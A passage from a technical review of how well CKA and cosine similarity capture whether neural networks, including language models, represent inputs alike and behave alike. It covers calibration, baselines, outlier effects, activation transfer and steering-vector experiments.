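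High CKA and low neighbour overlap can also occur together. Treny Ortega (2026), in *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?*, compared ten models that turn the text of scientific papers into vectors. The models arranged the average positions of 26 disciplines similarly, as measured mainly by corrected CKA. But within a discipline and period, two models agreed on only 8 of a paper's 25 nearest neighbours on average.

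The table's result for corrected CKA is hard to explain, because the chance level of corrected CKA is already 0 in every layer and calibration should subtract almost nothing. When Shi and colleagues calibrated corrected CKA in four families of language models, its trend changed by at most 0.06.

Gröger and colleagues also found that RBF CKA with a very narrow bandwidth fell to about 0 after calibration, and they argue from this that the distances between neighbours differ across models. This is weak evidence, because such a bandwidth gives any two networks a raw score near 1, as described earlier.

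### CKA can fall when the order of distances stays the same

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues pointed out that CKA can fall even if the order of all distances is the same in two networks. For example, two networks could be identical except that one has an extra unit for each input, active only for that input. If each extra unit has size a, every squared distance grows by 2a², so the order of the distances and all the nearest neighbours stay the same. But as a grows, linear CKA falls towards √(D/(n − 1)), practically the same limit as for the strong irrelevant noise discussed earlier.

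Corrected CKA wouldn't change in this example, because the extra units affect only the diagonal of the Gram matrix. But it can fall when the distortion is nonlinear, for instance when long distances grow more than short ones.

A low CKA with high neighbour overlap therefore doesn't prove that two networks are similar only locally. Both could rank all pairs of inputs from closest to farthest in the same order and still have a low CKA. In practice, this doesn't seem to be the main reason vision and language models differ. Shi and colleagues fitted the squared distances in one model to those in the other for 136 pairs of models. Allowing any increasing curve instead of a straight line explained only about 0.1% more of the discrepancy. Most of what the straight line left unexplained came from differences in which distances were larger.

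### The threshold can come from the wrong layers

Their stronger objection concerns the search over layers. The threshold for the maximum follows the layer pair with the highest chance level, which needn't be the pair with the highest actual score. Suppose a small model's best layer pair scores 0.40 and its threshold is 0.10. A larger model's best pair scores 0.45, but another of its layers has a high effective dimension and raises the threshold to 0.25. The calibrated scores are 0.33 and 0.27, which reverses the order even if the best pairs in both models have the same chance level.

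Shi and colleagues tested this on the four language-model families. They measured the trend as the rank correlation between CKA and model size, averaged over vision models.

| Family | Trend of the raw maximum | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In the first three families, the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score. In Pythia it grew more slowly, and the trend remained. Comparing fixed layers, either halfway through each network or at the end, did not change the sign of the calibrated trend in any of the four families.

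Some of their other results complicate the explanation. They expected the LLaMA-1 trend to hold if they calibrated each layer pair before taking the maximum, but it reversed again, to −0.88. Preprocessing also affected the trends. With activations from halfway through the networks, the BLOOMZ trend was 0.70 when they clipped extreme activations and −1.00 when they didn't. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend.

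Researchers also disagree about why wider models have a higher CKA. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, doubt that results for random matrices apply to trained networks. If wider layers were more like random noise, the inner products between raw activation vectors would shrink with width, but they didn't in 30 models. Bangachev and colleagues suggest instead that wider models have more room to keep the directions for different attributes apart, which makes their representations more similar.

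Their measurement is an imperfect guide to chance CKA, because raw inner products include the mean that centring removes. Gröger and colleagues measured the chance level directly in vision models that shared a training method but differed in width, and found that it did rise with width (correlation 0.88). Both explanations could be partly right.

So neither the rise in raw CKA nor its disappearance after calibrating the maximum over layers is good evidence about whether large models converge on one overall arrangement. Huh and colleagues had reported only "a very weak trend" with CKA and based their case for convergence mainly on neighbour overlap. Corrected CKA between layers chosen in advance would be a better test, since its chance level is 0 at every width.

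### Shuffled and untrained baselines

Comparing a score with scores from randomly shuffled pairings of the inputs (a permutation null) corrects for agreement that would arise with any pairing, but not for agreement that arises because even untrained networks reflect the arrangement of their inputs, as described in the previous section.

| Baseline | What stays the same | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled inputs | Both sets of activations | Do the networks agree more than chance on how the inputs are arranged? |
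| Shuffled inputs, with the layer search repeated | The activations and the search | Is the best match better than such a search would find by chance? |
| Untrained networks | The inputs and the architecture | Do trained networks agree more than untrained ones? |

Suppose 1,000 inputs with an effective dimension of 10 pass through two untrained linear layers of 768 units. The layers' CKA is about 0.99, as calculated in the previous section, and averages about 0.01 after shuffling. Calibration would leave the score near 0.99, with a very small p-value, even though neither layer has learned anything.

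In an experiment that seems to contradict this, Gröger and colleagues passed the same random inputs through two unrelated random networks and got a calibrated CKA of zero. They conclude that calibration removes this kind of similarity however the representations arise. But for two random linear layers, the score with the correct pairing is (n − 1)/D times the shuffled average, where D is the effective dimension of the inputs. The two are close only if D is almost n − 1, which means that the inputs are all about equally far apart and have little structure for both layers to preserve. Independent random inputs come close to this when they have many more dimensions than there are inputs. Sentences and photographs usually don't, because some are much more alike than others.

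An untrained baseline doesn't replace the correction for chance either, because training can change the effective dimension a great deal. In Parra's experiment, it was 62 in the last block of untrained models and about three in models trained on machine code. With 243 inputs, those values give chance levels of 0.26 and 0.01, so ordinary CKA would be about 0.25 higher for the untrained pair even if the representations in each pair were unrelated. Using corrected CKA for both pairs removes this difference.

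## Whether the scores track what networks do

Two networks can have a CKA well above both the shuffled and the untrained baselines and still behave differently. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) uses a central criterion for similarity scores, which is that differences in the score should go with differences in behaviour. It leaves open which scores meet this criterion. Researchers have found cases where CKA fails it, both by hardly changing when behaviour does and by changing a lot when behaviour doesn't.

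### Deleting principal components

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, took the last layer of BERT, an early language model with 768 units per layer, and deleted its principal components, starting with the smallest. They trained a linear classifier on the remaining components to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. With all components present, the classifier was 80% accurate, where chance is 50%. For each similarity measure, they recorded how many components had to be deleted before the reduced layer differed more from the original than BERT models trained from different random seeds differ from each other.

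| Measure | Components deleted by then | Classifier's accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

The eigenvalue form of CKA explains the first row. The CKA between a layer and a copy that keeps only some of its components is

√(Σ λ² over the kept components / Σ λ² over all components).

Normalised Bures similarity, which is closely related to Procrustes alignment, has the same formula without the squares. If the variances of the 768 components fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the largest 23 components (3%) hold 52% of the variance but 97% of the squared variance. Comparing these 23 components with the full set gives a CKA of 0.99 and a Bures similarity of 0.72.

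The classifier measures what a linear readout can extract from the layer, not what BERT does with that information. Ding and colleagues didn't test how the deletions changed BERT's predictions. But the result confirms in a real model that CKA can change very little even when deletions remove much of a concept from a layer.

### The case for weighting by variance

Kornblith and colleagues deliberately weighted components by variance because networks trained from different seeds share mainly their largest components. A measure that gives small components more weight is also more affected by noise from the seed. Ding and colleagues found this with projection-weighted CCA, under which layer 7 of one BERT model was less similar to layer 7 of a model from another seed than to any other layer of its own network. Under CKA, it was more similar to the other model's layer 7 than to layers 4 and 10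 of its own network.

They then compared the measures on larger sets of representations. In each set, they took the most accurate representation as a reference and calculated the rank correlation between the other representations' distances from it and their differences from it in accuracy.

| What varied | Accuracy on | CKA | Procrustes | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Film reviews | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
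| Seed and deleted components | Film reviews | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numbers | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

CKA did best in the first row, which supports the weighting. The third row is more relevant to comparing finished models, because nobody had edited its representations. It covers 100 copies of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They did about equally well on ordinary sentence pairs, but their accuracy on pairs designed to mislead them ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. All three measures predicted some of this variation from ordinary sentences alone, and CKA predicted the least. In the last two rows, no measure was very useful.

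### Moving some of the inputs

CKA can also fall sharply even when the network's outputs stay the same. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) studied the effect of shifting some inputs' activations by the same distance in one direction. If the next layer's weights are at right angles to that direction, the shift doesn't change that layer's output.

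As the distance grows, the gap between moved and unmoved inputs becomes the only component that matters in the altered layer. CKA then depends on how much of the original variance lies along the same split. Its limit is

ρ/(1 − ρ) · |m|²/s² · √D,

where ρ is the share of inputs that stay in place, m is their mean activation in the original centred layer, s² is the average squared length of all the centred activations, and D is the effective dimension.

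For example, we can give network A a third unit that is 0 for the two soup sentences and 10 for the two film sentences. The modified network's CKA with the original falls to 0.39. As we increase the 10, CKA approaches 1 × 1/5 × 1.21, or 0.24, although the sentiment and topic units haven't changed. If we move the two "wonderful" sentences instead, the limit is 0.97, because network A already separates sentences mainly by sentiment.

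A single input can have the same effect if it moves far enough. With 10,000 inputs and an effective dimension of 25, a typical input would have to move about 45 times the typical distance from the mean to lower CKA to 0.71. Moving it farther can lower CKA to 0.0005. Language models produce very extreme activations, for example at the first token.

Davari and colleagues tested whether CKA tracks what a network does, using a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. In the last layer before the output, they shifted the activations of one class in a direction that crossed none of the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and shifted activations fell to nearly 0, but the same linear classifier still labelled over 90% of the images correctly with either set.

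They also trained the classifier to reach chosen CKA values between its layers while keeping its outputs the same. Its accuracy was 85.9% originally, and 85.4% both after they raised the CKA between the first and last layers and after they lowered the CKA between all layers. In another run, they made the table of CKA values between layers look like a Christmas tree, with an accuracy of 85.5%. In one of these runs, training had moved part of a single class away from the other images, although the objective didn't require this.

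These are deliberate manipulations, and Davari and colleagues say that such changes may never arise in many applications. But some networks come close. Davari and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Nguyen and colleagues, which found that a few dominant images caused the high CKA between the later layers of very wide networks. A low CKA is therefore weak evidence that two networks compute different things, at least until one has checked for outliers. *Contravariance Theory* adds that some of these problems can be fixed. If one first removes duplicated and redundant units and evens out the scaling of those that remain, representations that match exactly in the paper's sense have a CKA of 1.

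### How CKA ranks among 24 measures

*ReSi*, presented in 2025, compares 24 similarity measures on networks for graphs, language and images. Two of its six tests use models that differ only in their random seed, and check whether less similar representations go with larger differences in accuracy or predictions. Three others use groups of models trained in deliberately different ways, and check whether models from the same group look more similar. The last checks whether similarity falls as layers get farther apart.

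Across all tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and 11th for graphs. The table shows some of its results for one network of each kind, where 1 is the best possible score.

| Test of CKA | Graph network | BERT | Image network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with differences in accuracy | 0.27 | −0.06 | 0.36 |
| Correlation with differences in predictions | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
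| Separating models trained with different shortcuts | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

The second row is the more informative correlation, because models with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. The shortcuts in the third row were artificial clues to the correct label in the training data. CKA poorly distinguished BERT models that relied on these clues from those that didn't, and the best of the 24 measures reached only 0.64. So although CKA ranked first for language, one can't necessarily infer a language model's behaviour from it.

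### When categories dominate the score

The choice of inputs can make CKA measure little more than whether two networks distinguish the same categories. In 2026, Re-Align, a workshop on comparing representations, ran a challenge with two tracks. Entrants had to find either the 20 image models that agree most by CKA or the 1,000 images on which models agree least. *Dogs aren’t Cars*, which describes the winning entries in both tracks, argues that CKA mostly reflects agreement about categories when the images come from many categories.

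The formula for CKA explains why. Suppose two networks place the categories identically but arrange the images within each category in unrelated ways. If a share b of the variance lies between categories, and the variation within categories uses separate directions, then with enough images

CKA ≈ (b²/D_b) / (b²/D_b + (1 − b)²/D_w),

where D_b and D_w are the effective dimensions of the variation between and within categories. Ten categories span at most nine dimensions, while differences between individual images can spread over many more. With b at 0.5, D_b at 9 and D_w at 100, CKA is 0.92. If we kept only the images from one category, it would be about 0.

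*Dogs aren't Cars* reports a pattern of this kind. Architectures that had seemed similar no longer did when the images showed only dog breeds. The models that were most similar on mixed images had the lowest capacity, and the paper suggests that such models can represent little besides the categories. This explanation fits the formula, since raising b from 0.5 to 0.7 would raise CKA from 0.92 to 0.98, but the ranking alone doesn't prove that capacity is the cause.

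*Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* recommends measuring alignment on both natural and controlled inputs, and testing it on held-out categories. For a concept that varies within categories, CKA is most useful when calculated within a category.

### Language models with similar representations and different answers

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, May 2026) compared 14 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. The average CKA between models was higher on problems that at most four of them solved (0.897) than on problems that at least ten solved (0.830). It was also higher where two models gave different answers (0.951) than where they gave the same answer (0.906).

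The first result doesn't hold in mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. The second result is uncertain because the groups of problems differ in size, and ordinary CKA is higher for small groups. But models with a CKA above 0.9 can clearly give different answers.

Usama and Chang also located the first layer from which a linear classifier could predict, better than chance, whether a model would answer correctly. CKA averaged 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. They conclude that the models read the problems similarly but reason differently. The drop could also occur because a language model's last layers prepare its choice of the next token, and these models have different vocabularies. The paper also gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. All the activations come from the last token of the prompt, so they can't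 show how the models reason in the text they write afterwards.

Usama and Chang's causal test has a similar limitation. A classifier trained on one model was 66% accurate at predicting whether another would answer correctly, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the classifier used changed only 1.5 to 5.5% of answers. They take this to mean that the models share information they don't use. But a classifier could predict correctness just by detecting how hard a question is, and a model wouldn't need that information to choose its answer.

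### Training for a higher CKA

If a higher CKA meant that representations had more in common, training a network to raise CKA should also increase agreement on new data. Notaro, Rossato and Puthusserypady tested this in *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (November 2026), using a network that identifies imagined movements from EEG, the electrical activity recorded on the scalp. They added a penalty of 1 − CKA between the representations of different people's recordings and varied its weight from 0 to 30.

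CKA rose within training batches, but agreement between people about which movements are similar, measured by RSA on held-out recordings, fell from 0.153 to 0.135. The noise ceiling fell more, by 0.074, so the gap between agreement and its ceiling narrowed, which on its own would have suggested an improvement.

The experiment covers one architecture and 19 people, and the choice among three seeds accounted for more than half of the variation in these measures, so the fall of 0.018 could be due to chance. CKA stayed near 0.545 on the training data even at the highest weight, and the network's accuracy was only 0.24 to 0.25, where random guessing would give 0.20. A network that learned the task better, or reached a higher CKA, might give a different result.

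### Moving activations from one model to another

For concept vectors, the practical question is whether a vector from one network has the same effect in another. Cárdenas Piepereit ran a related test with whole activations in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (August 2026). For each pair of models, a small network learned to translate one model's middle-layer activations into the other's. For three pairs, 45 to 50% of the translated activations were closer to the target model's activation for the same question than to its activations for the other 19 questions.

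The second test inserted a translated activation into the target model while it wrote a text, then checked which question the text most resembled. When the activation was translated from Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini, the text matched the original question in 7 of 30 trials, compared with none when the activation came from a different question. When Mistral-7B was the target, no text matched in 30 trials from either source model, although the translated activations had matched just as well in the first test.

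Even where the transfer worked, the model didn't usually answer the question. For example, an activation for "What is the square of 9?" led to a text about the area of a triangle. With 30 trials per pair, the positive result is only just significant (p = 0.047 after correction). Cárdenas Piepereit couldn't determine why Mistral failed. One possible reason is that a translated activation can be the closest of 20 and still be wrong in directions that the rest of the model depends on.

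### Steering vectors that work without pointing the same way

Within one model, a vector built from one dataset can work on another even if it has almost no cosine similarity with the second dataset's own vector. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (July 2026) gives models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as the opinion of a Stanford professor, and adds vectors meant to make the models mention the hint in their written reasoning. In Gemma-3 12B, the vector built from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, raised the share of responses mentioning the hint by 26 percentage points on MMLU. The vector built from BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, also worked on MMLU, although the cosine similarity between the two vectors was 0.04.

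High cosines didn't guarantee that steering would have an effect either. In Qwen-3.5 9B, the vectors from different datasets had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64, but steering did almost nothing. In Gemma-3 4B, the vectors for the four kinds of hint had an average cosine of 0.88 at a middle layer, the same as in the 12B model, but steering worked reliably only in the 12B model.

The cosine similarity of 0.04 is less striking than it seems, because the BBH vector comes from layer 3 and the MMLU vector from layer 10, and each was added at its own layer. The change made at layer 3 may well point along the MMLU vector by the time it reaches layer 10. Measuring the change at layer 10 would test this.

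Another comparison avoids this problem. At the same layer, vectors optimised to make the model mention hints had cosines within 0.04 of zero with the difference-of-means vectors, and the study describes the two kinds of vector as having similar effects. But these cosines come from a set of science questions where the difference-of-means vector raised mentions by only 6 points, give or take 9. The clear agreement between methods was on MMLU, where they raised mentions by 24 to 28 points.

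Still, geometry gives good reason to expect such results. Suppose a behaviour increases fastest when the activation moves in some direction g. The effect of a small push is then proportional to the cosine between the steering vector and g. If one vector has a cosine of a with g, and a second has a cosine of c with the first, the second vector's cosine with g can be anything in the range

ac ± √((1 − a²)(1 − c²)).

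With a = 0.5 and c = 0.64, the range is −0.35 to 0.99, so the second vector could work twice as well as the first or have the opposite effect. With c = 0, the range is −0.87 to 0.87. The second vector is certain to push in the same direction as the first only if c is above √(1 − a²), which is 0.87 here. A cosine of 0.6 between concept vectors is far above chance, but on its own it doesn't guarantee that the two vectors will steer the network in the same direction.

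The direction g can also differ between datasets and models. In the steering study, a vector's effect on a new dataset correlated at 0.97 with the effect of that dataset's own vector, but at only 0.22 with the vector's effect on the dataset it came from. Shared test questions inflate the first figure, but the dataset a vector is applied to seems to matter more than the dataset it came from. Testing random vectors of the same length would show how much of the effect comes from adding any vector of that size.

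### Claims that need a behavioural test

CKA directly measures how similarly two networks arrange a given set of inputs, and the cosine measures the angle between two vectors. Only claims that go further, such as what the networks compute or what effect a vector will have, need behavioural tests.

| Claim | Test to add |
|---|---|
| Two networks behave alike | Compare their individual answers, including on inputs unlike the training data |
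| Two networks with a low CKA compute different things | Compare their outputs, then join half of one network to half of the other through a linear map |
| Two networks use a concept in the same way | Remove the concept's direction from each and compare how their outputs change |
| A vector from one network or dataset works in another | Add it there, and compare its effect with those of a local vector and a random one |
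| Training made representations more alike | Measure agreement, its noise ceiling and accuracy on held-out inputs |

In the third test, the control should be a random direction with the same variance, since removing any large component can disrupt a network. If removing the concept's direction changes nothing, the network may still use the concept, because it may also represent the concept along other directions.
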